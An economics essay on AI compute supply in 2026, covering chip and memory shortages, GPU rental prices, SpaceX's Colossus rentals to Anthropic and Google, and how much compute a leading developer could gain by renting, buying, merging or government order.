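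Larger additions to capacity come later. According to *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, TSMC's second fab in Arizona is scheduled to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and new 3-nanometre fabs in Taiwan and Japan are to follow in 2028. TSMC also expects its capacity for the newer 2-nanometre process to more than double in 2027, which lets phone chips move to it and frees 3-nanometre wafers for AI.

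The phone industry has few wafers left to give up. Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphones will use 437,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process in 2026. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, all of those wafers would be enough for only about 8 gigawatts of AI chips, a little over a quarter of what the world is adding this year. A quarter of the phone wafers would be enough for about 2 gigawatts.

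AI companies could also turn to older fabs. Dwarkesh Patel suggested making modern designs on the 7-nanometre process used for Nvidia's 2020-era A100, because much of the progress since then came from better design. Dylan Patel thought buyers might eventually become desperate enough to do this. But older processes fit less computing power on each chip, so a large model has to run across more chips, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. The loss in performance is therefore greater than the difference in the chips' peak speeds.

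### Memory

Nearly three-quarters of the wafers in Dylan Patel's gigawatt example are for memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times as much in the generation arriving in 2026.

Higher prices have brought little extra memory so far. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports a forecast that the market research firm IDC published on 2 December. According to IDC, AI orders and multi-year contracts tie up about half of memory makers' available capacity, and the makers' revenue will grow four- to fivefold in 2026. Production can't have grown anywhere near that fast, so most of the increase must come from higher prices. IDC expects the shortage to last until at least the second half of 2028, and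 says the new capacity due that year will go to AI and servers first. ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026) adds that some large cloud companies have secured supplies through 2030 and 2031.

Memory makers reacted slowly because they had just been through a slump, losing money in 2023 and building almost no new factories. According to Dylan Patel, AI models that reason at length before answering made a memory shortage predictable, but prices took about a year to reflect this. Memory makers then took another three to six months to start building. Patel expected no meaningful new factory space until late 2027 or 2028.

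Meanwhile, AI gets memory that would have gone into phones and computers. IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and a further 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, about a quarter below the 2025 level. PC shipments are forecast to fall by nearly as much.

Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% cut in consumer devices would free about 7% of all DRAM. In bits, that equals nearly 80% of the HBM that AI needed in 2026. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so the freed wafers would yield only 20–27% of the HBM needed. The gain is probably even smaller, because the cheap phones disappearing from the market contain the least memory.

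### Packaging, power and data centres

Some shortages have eased. Until recently the worst was in packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. Most AI chips use a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS. Chiam and colleagues found that CoWoS capacity was becoming less of a constraint, partly because other companies can do similar work and partly because extra packaging lines are useless without wafers to package. TSMC said in October that CoWoS demand remained strong and that it would provide enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

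Power is also easier to expand than chip production, since there are many ways to generate it. Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, but developers can also use ship engines, converted aircraft engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Dylan Patel's firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment. These alternatives often cost more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of running a chip. Patel estimated that doubling the price of power would raise the hourly cost of an H100 only from about $1.40 to $1.50. Buyers who earn far more than that from the chip can afford inefficient generators.

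A data centre can also take much less time to build than a fab. Amazon has built one in as little as eight months. But skilled labour could become scarce. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed around 5,000 people at its peak, and at that ratio 100 gigawatts would need over 400,000 workers. Dylan Patel expects factories in Asia to assemble more of each data centre before shipping it, which would reduce the work on site.

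Political opposition may be harder to overcome with money. By August, Dylan Patel was describing bans and moratoriums on data centres in New York and Texas, and an attempt in Ohio to make builders pay their neighbours' property tax. In March he had thought there would always be somewhere to build in a large country with 50 states.

### Rental prices in 2026

Rental prices for AI chips rose in 2026, although a chip normally becomes cheaper to rent as faster ones arrive. *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (聯合新聞網, 2026) reports figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 rose from just under $2 an hour at the start of the year to nearly $3 by August. The price of the newer B200 rose from just under $5 an hour to between $5.50 and $5.80.

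Other data show much larger increases for newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an October analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, using Ornn Data figures. Since January, rents had risen 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, an improved H100. A Russian account of the same analysis, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), puts these increases at 54%, 111% and 143%, and adds that H100 and B200 rents fell by about 23% early in the year before rising.

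Advertised and actual prices differ too. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, especially for the B200, but all these sources show rents rising since January.

AI labs pay more than these prices when they need a lot of compute quickly, because they want large, secure blocks of chips, which the short-term market rarely offers. Dwarkesh Patel cites a report that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips. That is about $11 per chip per hour, roughly twice the short-term price.

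Long-term contracts partly protect buyers from price increases. Dylan Patel expects most compute to cost less than $20 million per megawatt a year even at the end of 2027, because buyers usually sign for it before it is built. A developer that committed early keeps its old price, while one whose revenue has just jumped has to buy at the new price.

We cannot infer the supply elasticity, e, from the rise in rents alone. Supply grew enormously in 2026, but mostly because of decisions companies made before prices rose. To measure e, we would need to know how many extra chips were made because of the higher prices, and for most of the supply chain those chips don't exist yet.

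### Why larger build-outs take longer

Epoch AI has argued that growth in compute will slow even if investors remain willing to pay. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once. To get many more, it needs new data centres, then power plants, then fabs, and each takes longer to build than the one before.

| Value of a developer's compute | Main thing it must wait for | Epoch AI's estimate of the wait |
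|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 years |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. Investors prefer to expand in steps, paying for one round of compute and seeing what it earns before deciding on the next, so longer construction delays each decision. Epoch AI estimated that a trillion-dollar stock of compute would arrive around 2035, instead of about 2030 as a simple extrapolation would suggest.

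So far, developers have not slowed down in this way. Epoch AI based its extrapolation on OpenAI's compute growing about 2.2-fold a year, measured by spending. OpenAI has since said it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. AI companies have also committed to more spending before the previous round has paid off, as Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments show. But spending is only beginning to reach the levels at which Epoch AI expects the longest waits, so the argument has not been fully tested.

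Epoch AI gives several reasons why the slowdown might be smaller. Better forecasts of what a model will earn could let investors commit sooner. Construction can also go much faster than usual. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when similar projects typically took one to two years. Epoch AI accepts that each tenfold increase might add only four months, but still expects a slowdown.

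### Whether profits will draw out more chips

High prices should eventually bring more supply, and the possible profits are huge. In the August interview, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that spending $6 billion on a fab, including its building and tools, would produce a gigawatt of new AI chips every year. He assumed that each gigawatt would earn $100 billion a year. Over five years, the first year's chips would earn for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years and $1.5 trillion of revenue. Even if data centres, power and AI research took half of that, the rest would be more than 100 times the original investment.

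The assumed revenue is high. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the middle of Dylan Patel's range for what the labs currently earn, total revenue would be about $525 billion. Half of that is still more than 40 times the cost of the fab, so the conclusion holds, and it seems strange that nobody would make the investment.

But the companies that would have to expand receive only a small part of this revenue. TSMC sells wafers, ASML sells machines and Zeiss sells mirrors. If AI demand collapses after they expand, they will be left with empty factories. They have been through booms and busts before, so they distrust forecasts of enormous growth. Dylan Patel compares the supply chain to a whip, because a change in demand at one end takes time to reach the other. AI labs ask for a number of chips, Nvidia plans for somewhat fewer, and companies further up the chain plan for fewer still.

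Dwarkesh Patel asked why the labs don't pay for the expansion themselves. Dylan Patel agreed that giving Zeiss $10 billion to expand would help, but said somebody would have to do the same for every other company in the supply chain. He did not expect this to happen in 2026, 2027 or 2028, because the labs' revenue would still be far below the industry's capital expenditure.

By the autumn, the price signal had reached the far end of the supply chain. ASML had begun to demand large down payments, and some customers wanted to place orders for 2030. TSMC was trying to build and equip about 20 fabs at once instead of its usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Analysts expected its capital expenditure to rise from at most $64 billion in 2026 to $75–90 billion in 2027. The AI boom began in late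 2022, but Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC's capital expenditure did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

Predictions of lasting scarcity also have a poor record. Dwarkesh Patel recalls the biologist Paul Ehrlich's bet with the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would become more expensive during the 1980s. Ehrlich lost because producers and users found ways around the shortages and prices fell. Patel thinks chips are different because their supply responds much less to price and they have fewer substitutes. That seems right for the next two or three years, since a mining company can reopen a closed mine but ASML has no idle EUV machines. It is much less certain for the 2030s.

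Supply is therefore more elastic the longer buyers can wait. Suppose the elasticity is 0.2 in the first year and rises to 1 once new factories open. If spending doubled and stayed at that level, buyers would get 12% more new chips at first and 41% more several years later, when the burst of software progress might already be over.

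## How compute already passes from trailing to leading developers

A developer that cannot wait for new chip factories can try to take over chips that another company already runs. Anthropic and Google both did this in 2026 through deals with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed his AI company xAI in February. By early June, SpaceX had agreed to rent hundreds of thousands of chips to the two developers, whose models compete with its Grok model.

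### Why an owner rents to a rival

The owner of a chip can use it or rent it out. If a tenant would earn more from the chip than the owner does, any rent between those two amounts leaves both better off. Suppose a trailing developer earns $10 million a year from a megawatt of chips, and a leading developer would earn $40 million from the same chips. At a rent of $25 million a year, each gains $15 million a year without anyone building more compute.

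Current sales are only part of what a chip is worth to its owner. A developer that hopes to catch up also values the research it could do with the chip, and it may fear that a rival would use the compute to take its customers. Refusing to rent does little to stop a rival that can easily rent elsewhere. In a shortage like that of 2026, a refusal might hold the rival back, so the owner has a reason to ask for a higher rent.

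Dwarkesh Patel expects that as the best models earn more from each chip, developers with little revenue will find it harder to compete for compute and catch up.

### Anthropic's rental of Colossus

The two companies signed a deal on 3 May, although they had been on bad terms at the start of the year. In January, Anthropic banned xAI from using its Claude models (Buntz, 2026, *From DeepMind to Colossus*), and in February Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil".

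Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. The capacity was to arrive within the month and serve Claude's subscribers, and Anthropic doubled some of their usage limits the same day. Musk wrote that he was happy to lease the site after meeting Anthropic's team, since SpaceX had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. On 20 May, Anthropic's Tom Brown said the company would also use chips in Colossus 2, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*.

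SpaceX published the price in the prospectus for its share sale, and the June terms in an amended version, the *S-1/A*. Anthropic's October prospectus gives much larger sums, which Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports.

| Terms as of | Chips | Monthly price at full delivery | Maximum total | Either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
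| 6 May 2026 | Over 220,000, all in Colossus 1 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| June 2026 | About 325,000 in Colossus 1 and 2 | $1.25 billion | $44–46 billion, to May 2029 | After three months |
| October 2026 | Not published | About $3.1 billion, from December | $120.5 billion, into 2029 | From January and March 2027, under separate agreements |

The figures differ mainly because the deal kept growing. Some news reports pair the price of $1.25 billion with 220,000 chips, which overstates the price per chip by about 50%. With 325,000 chips, the price is about $5.30 per chip per hour. In September, Reuters reported a total of $84.5 billion, based on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus.

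Actual payments fit this sequence. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that SpaceX's largest customer paid it about $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter, which is between the June and October rates. SpaceX does not name the customer, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic.

The June terms allow a rough check of the gains-from-trade argument. Colossus 1 has a little over 300 megawatts. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that 110,000 recent chips take about a fifth of a gigawatt, so the other 105,000 chips probably need about 190 megawatts more. Anthropic was therefore paying roughly $30 million a year per megawatt. A year earlier, SpaceX's AI business had earned about $5 million per megawatt, including the revenue of the social network X, on the figures in Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*.

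If Anthropic earned the $30–40 million per megawatt that Dylan Patel estimated for leading labs, SpaceX took most of the gain from the deal, as an owner can when chips are scarce. This calculation leaves out whatever SpaceX might later have earned from Grok by using the same chips for research.

The deal gave Anthropic a useful but modest increase in compute. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents and thinks Anthropic had at least a million at the end of 2025. Allowing for some growth by May, the site added perhaps 20–30% to Anthropic's compute, which is two to three months of growth for a company whose compute triples each year.

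### Google and other tenants

Google signed its agreement with SpaceX on 5 June. It will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, along with other processors and memory, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Dwarkesh Patel's figure of $900 million is evidently the same price, rounded. Google can cancel or take fewer chips if SpaceX misses the end-of-September delivery deadline by more than a month. After December, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

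Google's rent works out at about $55 million per megawatt a year, more than leading labs typically earn from a megawatt, so current revenue alone doesn't explain the deal. The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* reports that Google described it as bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses. A company might overpay for a few months to avoid turning away customers it hopes to keep for years. Critics cited in 卜's *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释* considered the prices above market and suspected circular financing, in which companies prop up one another's revenue. The timing of both contracts suited SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public.

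Epoch AI estimates that Google also owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. The 110,000 chips are a small addition to that, and Google rents far more to others, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models compete with its own. Meta was trying to catch up with the leading developers when it signed its deal, so in that case compute passed to a trailing developer.

*SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, agreed in June to rent chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month through 2029, or $6.3 billion in all. So a company without a leading model can still rent a large number of chips if its investors will pay. SpaceX also discussed leasing compute to Microsoft over the summer, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

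SpaceX went further with Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool. In April it agreed to supply Cursor with compute and got an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. It has since completed the purchase. A chip owner whose models attract too few customers can therefore keep its chips and buy a business that has customers.

### Spare chips or a better use for them

SpaceX may have had little use for Colossus 1, so none of this proves that Anthropic outbid a use that SpaceX valued. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX tried to train Grok across Colossus 1 and two other sites more than ten miles away, but network delays made this impractical. A large training run splits one job among many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the slowest chips and connections hold back the rest. Colossus 1 had an ageing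 network and several generations of chips, whereas the newer sites use one generation.

These faults matter much less for inference, because each copy of a model can run on a small group of chips. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly for inference, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The site could therefore work well for serving Claude's customers even though it worked badly for training Grok.

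SpaceX also had few Grok users to serve instead. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* reports that downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, though a controversy over sexualised images had inflated the January number. It also cites The Information's finding that SpaceX was getting only about 11% of its chips' theoretical computing power, while rival labs got 40%. At 40%, the same chips would do more than three and a half times as much work. These percentages probably come from training, so they are a poor guide to what Anthropic gained by running inference.

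SpaceX's first prospectus described the deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity". The June version refers instead to a portion of SpaceX's capacity and adds that the company has enough for its own models. The spare-capacity explanation is probably mostly right for Colossus 1. The trade still benefited both sides, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer with better software can get chips from one that wants to use them.

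The later deals are harder to explain this way. Colossus 2 has modern, uniform chips, and SpaceX was training Grok 5 there when it rented part of the site to Anthropic. By November, renting was competing with SpaceX's own projects. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk sidelined Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator, and told engineers that wasting chips was a firing offence. He also warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities. If SpaceX acts on that, it will behave as the gains-from-trade argument predicts.

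So far, though, SpaceX has mostly bought more chips. It spent $16.4 billion on its AI business in the third quarter, according to CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Its compute reached 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Anthropic's June contract and Google's together take about 0.7 gigawatts. Even allowing for the other rentals, SpaceX probably had more compute for itself than a year before. If priced like those two contracts, Anthropic's later additions could take another 0.4–0.7 gigawatts, so SpaceX has to keep building quickly to keep its own share from shrinking.

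This expansion also makes it harder to say how much compute has passed from trailing to leading developers. When SpaceX buys new chips to rent out, it acts as a cloud company, and another cloud company might have bought those chips if SpaceX had not. The rental takes compute from a trailing developer only if SpaceX would otherwise have used the chips for Grok.

All these deals also came before any developer had fully automated its research. Anthropic's advantage in May was having more customers than it could serve, and it had been rationing their use of Claude. A much larger lead in software would let a leader offer more for chips, but their owner might then be using all of them and fear the leader more.

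### How firmly a tenant holds its chips

A developer that rents compute can lose it at short notice. Musk wrote on 28 May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short lease, and that if compute became very tight SpaceX "might need it back". He described the deal as a 180-day lease, which matches the June terms of three months plus 90 days' notice.

The October terms give Anthropic somewhat more security. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement or before March on the other. Depending on the exact dates, the first could end in April and the second by the end of June. Anthropic would pay less than $22 billion from December until then, so either side could end the agreements before most of the $120.5 billion is paid. Most of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft cannot be cancelled.

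In November, an unconfirmed account of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that the SpaceX rental would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, but he expected the opposite. Infobae found no report that either company had given notice.

If a tenant automated its research and pulled far ahead, the owner could use the notice clause to demand a higher rent. The tenant could probably afford it, since its models would do much more with the chips than the owner's could. SpaceX told the US financial regulator in June that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity, or use it for its own models. That would give it a strong bargaining position. But an owner that still hoped to catch up, or that feared what its rival would do next, might refuse to renew at any price.

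Even then, the tenant would keep the chips during the notice period. At five times the ordinary pace, 90 days would be enough for about 15 months of progress.

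## How much a leader could gain by taking over rivals' compute

SpaceX's first rental to Anthropic added as much compute as two or three months of growth. A developer with a much larger lead could try to take over far more, but the world's supply limits how much it could gain. If it already uses a tenth of the world's AI compute, taking all the rest would multiply its supply by ten, however large its lead in software.

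### Who uses the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large developers were using at the end of 2025. The shares in the table are based on an assumed total of 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide. The last column applies the years-of-trend formula to an extreme case where the developer takes over every other AI chip in the world while compute is tripling each year.

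| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of world | Gain from taking all the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 2.0 years |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 2.1 years |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 2.4 years |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 2.5 years |
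| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 3.0 years |

The world total is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that chip-makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and that 16 million were running, assuming that chips start running three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running, and every share in the table rises by a third. The five developers together therefore used between 38% and 51% of the world's compute.

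The evidence is much better for some developers than for others. OpenAI has published its power capacity. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Google and Meta don't publish how much of their large fleets their AI labs get. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI infers from this and other evidence that DeepMind uses between a third and two-thirds of the total. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's lab uses 33–80% of Meta's compute. Much of the rest of Meta's compute runs the systems that choose which posts and adverts people see.

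These shares have since changed. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and growing faster than OpenAI's, which triples each year. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, with roughly 1.1 million left for its own lab after it rented out Colossus 1. If OpenAI and Anthropic both quadruple their compute in 2026 while the world's stock triples, their combined share will rise from about 18% to 24%.

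### A gain that comes once

If a developer went from 10% of the world's compute to 40%, its compute would quadruple, which is equivalent to about 1.3 years of growth if compute triples every year. Going from 10% to 100% would be equivalent to 2.1 years.

If the developer raises its share to 40% within a single year, its compute grows twelvefold that year instead of threefold. The next year its compute triples, like everyone else's, so its lead over its old trend stays at 1.3 years. Once it has all the world's compute, its compute can grow only as fast as chip-makers can expand the world's supply.

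A more realistic ceiling leaves out the chips that run advertising systems or serve smaller companies. If OpenAI had absorbed the compute of the other four developers at the end of 2025, it would have had 3.5 times as much, a gain of about 14 months.

The same transfer would matter more if compute were growing slowly. Once AI chips take up all the capacity of the most advanced factories, compute grows roughly 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 40% of compute is equivalent to 2.6 years of growth, and going from 10% to 100% is equivalent to 4.3 years. A takeover in the 2030s could therefore matter more than one in 2027, if the leader still had a small share.

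### How concentrated compute may become anyway

The leader will probably have a sizeable share of the world's compute by the time AI research is automated. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the top two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the world's, for example by quadrupling each year while the total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

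That growth doesn't depend on fully automated research. It continues the trend of 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't count as acceleration. A leader that had automated its research and seized the same chips would only get them sooner. Epoch AI calculates that once developers can no longer increase their share, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the world's spending on AI chips and data centres more than doubled every year.

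Dylan Patel expects this to happen sooner. In the August interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would take 40–50% of the compute added in 2027, based on contracts they had already signed. He thought they would control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028 if the trend continued.

Their share of new chips would have to keep rising for that to happen. If the world adds as many gigawatts as he forecasts, and each year's chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, the two companies would need about 60% of the capacity added in 2028 to hold half of the world's total. Patel said that taking 70–80% of that year's additions would be impossible at anything close to current prices, and thought they might have to pay $25–50 million a year per megawatt. At those prices, 50 gigawatts would cost $1.25–2.5 trillion a year, at least nine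 times what the two companies together were earning in the autumn of 2026.

Dean's (2025) *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projected that the leading company's share of compute would rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. The forecast has held up fairly well so far, as its projection of around 9% for the start of 2026 was only slightly below Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI.

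If one company holds 20–25% of all AI compute when it automates its research, taking over rivals' compute could multiply its own by four to five at most. If compute normally grows threefold a year, that gain equals 1.3–1.5 years of growth.

### Five ways to take over compute

The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Route | Who has to agree | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Outbidding others for new capacity | The cloud company and its lenders | One to two years |
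| Renting chips that are already running | The owner | Weeks to months |
| Buying a company | Its board and shareholders, and competition authorities | Months to about two years |
| Merging with a rival | Both boards and both sets of shareholders, and competition authorities | Months to about two years |
| Government order | The government, and perhaps the courts | Unknown, possibly weeks |

A leader could gain the most compute by outbidding others for new chips, because if the total stock of compute triples in a year, new chips make up two-thirds of it at the end. A developer that started with 10% of the stock and bought half of the new chips would finish the year with 37% of the total. But cloud companies sell most capacity before they build it, so a developer that automated its research tomorrow would find much of next year's supply already sold.

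Renting is the fastest way companies have used to get rivals' compute. SpaceX promised Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1 within a month. An owner can rent out only chips that it hasn't already promised to somebody else. According to Dylan Patel, SpaceX and Meta are unusual in building data centres without first finding a customer, so they can decide later whether to use the compute or sell it.

Buying a rival is slower, and it may bring in few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a buyer would mainly get their contracts with cloud companies. A buyer of Anthropic would also be paying mostly for Claude and its customers, which a leader with far better models has little use for. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, while the servers and networking for 5 gigawatts cost $200–250 billion. Anthropic's price would fall if investors noticed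 how far ahead the leader was.

A rival's owners may also refuse to sell. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company owned by its founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects the majority of the board. Outside shareholders could not accept even a very high bid for the company if the founders objected.

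A merger paid for in shares needs no cash, but two leading developers would gain surprisingly little from it. If OpenAI and Anthropic had combined their compute at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have gained the equivalent of about six months of compute growth at the trend rate, and Anthropic about ten months.

Competition authorities would examine either kind of deal. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days, and a full investigation often takes around a year. Nvidia announced in September 2020 that it would buy the chip designer Arm, and gave up 17 months later, after US regulators had sued to block the deal. If automated research made progress five times as fast, about seven years of ordinary progress would happen in 17 months. Renting compute usually needs no merger approval, so a leader in a hurry has another reason to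 prefer it.

### Consolidation by government order

A government could move chips between companies without waiting for them to agree on a price. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the US president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to shut down the most advanced projects of trailing companies and sell most of their compute to the leader. This raises the leader's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, an increase that would otherwise take ten months if its compute were tripling every year.

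Nobody has tried this, so we can only guess how long it would take. A president can sign an order in a day, but companies could challenge it in court, and engineers would still have to move the leader's work onto unfamiliar machines. In 2026, American politicians were instead trying to restrict new data centres, and Dylan Patel expected them to limit how labs used their best models, even internally. A government that fears what the leading developer is building may not want to give it more chips.

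China has more to gain from unifying its compute. Dean forecast that Chinese companies would keep a roughly constant 12–13% of the world's compute, but that the state would combine it into a single national effort. The share of the world's compute that China has working on the most advanced AI would then rise from 2% to 12% by the end of 2027. This sixfold increase, on top of growth in the world's total, is equivalent to about 1.6 years of growth at threefold a year.

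China has turned out to have less compute than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. That is no more than Anthropic alone was using. Unification would not by itself give China more compute than the American leaders, but it could still greatly increase the compute of a single Chinese lab, since Dylan Patel estimates that the leading ones other than ByteDance each have 200 megawatts or less.

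### Why owners may keep their chips

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A leader would need access to their chips to gain much compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle already rent large amounts to leading developers. Google and Meta have large labs of their own, and other businesses that need the chips.

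Epoch AI's central estimates are that about a third of Google's compute serves outside cloud customers, a fifth runs Google's other services, and DeepMind and its products use the rest. A leader could outbid the cloud customers when their contracts end. Meta's recommendation systems support an advertising business that takes in more than $200 billion a year, so Meta would be reluctant to do without them. It might still sell the chips that add least to its sales, and Epoch AI notes that Meta may begin selling some capacity.

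Owning chips has not been enough to lead in AI. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes Google, Meta and xAI as spending heavily without keeping up with OpenAI and Anthropic. It attributes this to leadership turnover at Meta and the burden of many existing products at Google. A company with plenty of compute and disappointing models is the most natural seller, and SpaceX became one. But Google and Meta earn large profits from other businesses and can afford to keep trying.

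Contracts limit how quickly a leader could acquire the remaining compute. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tracks signed compute contracts and attributes $730 billion of the $1.57 trillion total to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic. The tracker leaves out compute that Google and Meta build for themselves, and counts some contracts at their maximum value. Even so, it suggests that if either OpenAI or Anthropic pulled ahead, much of the compute for rent would already be promised to the other.

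Anthropic's agreement with Amazon alone requires it to pay at least $110 billion by April 2036, however little compute it uses, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Such contracts normally keep compute with the developer that signed them. But if a rival took away that developer's customers, it would still owe the payments without the income to cover them. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* (2026) reports Amodei's warning that a company that bought $1 trillion of compute and then earned $800 billion would go bankrupt. A trailing developer in that position would have to transfer its compute to another company, and the leader could probably pay the most for it.

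### Export controls, security and unfamiliar chips

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. They do little to limit what an American leader could gain, because China has only about 5% of the world's compute. They limit a Chinese leader far more. The United States has more than 70% of the world's compute, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), and a Chinese company could use very little of it except by renting it through cloud services or smuggling chips.

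Security rules out some of the compute that is for sale. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026) that labs cannot rely on short-term cloud rentals, because they have to protect their weights and their customers' data. The problem is worse when a lab rents from a rival, which controls the building and the machines. A leader could run its older models there and keep its best one in its own data centers, but then the rented chips would do little for its most advanced research.

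Differences between chips are a smaller obstacle to using a rival's compute than they used to be. About three-quarters of Google's AI compute comes from TPUs, which Google designs itself, and code written for Nvidia's chips needs a lot of rewriting to run well on them. In 2025 OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips. But Anthropic already divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, using software it developed for the purpose, as UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports. Automated engineers should also be able to rewrite code for another chip quickly.

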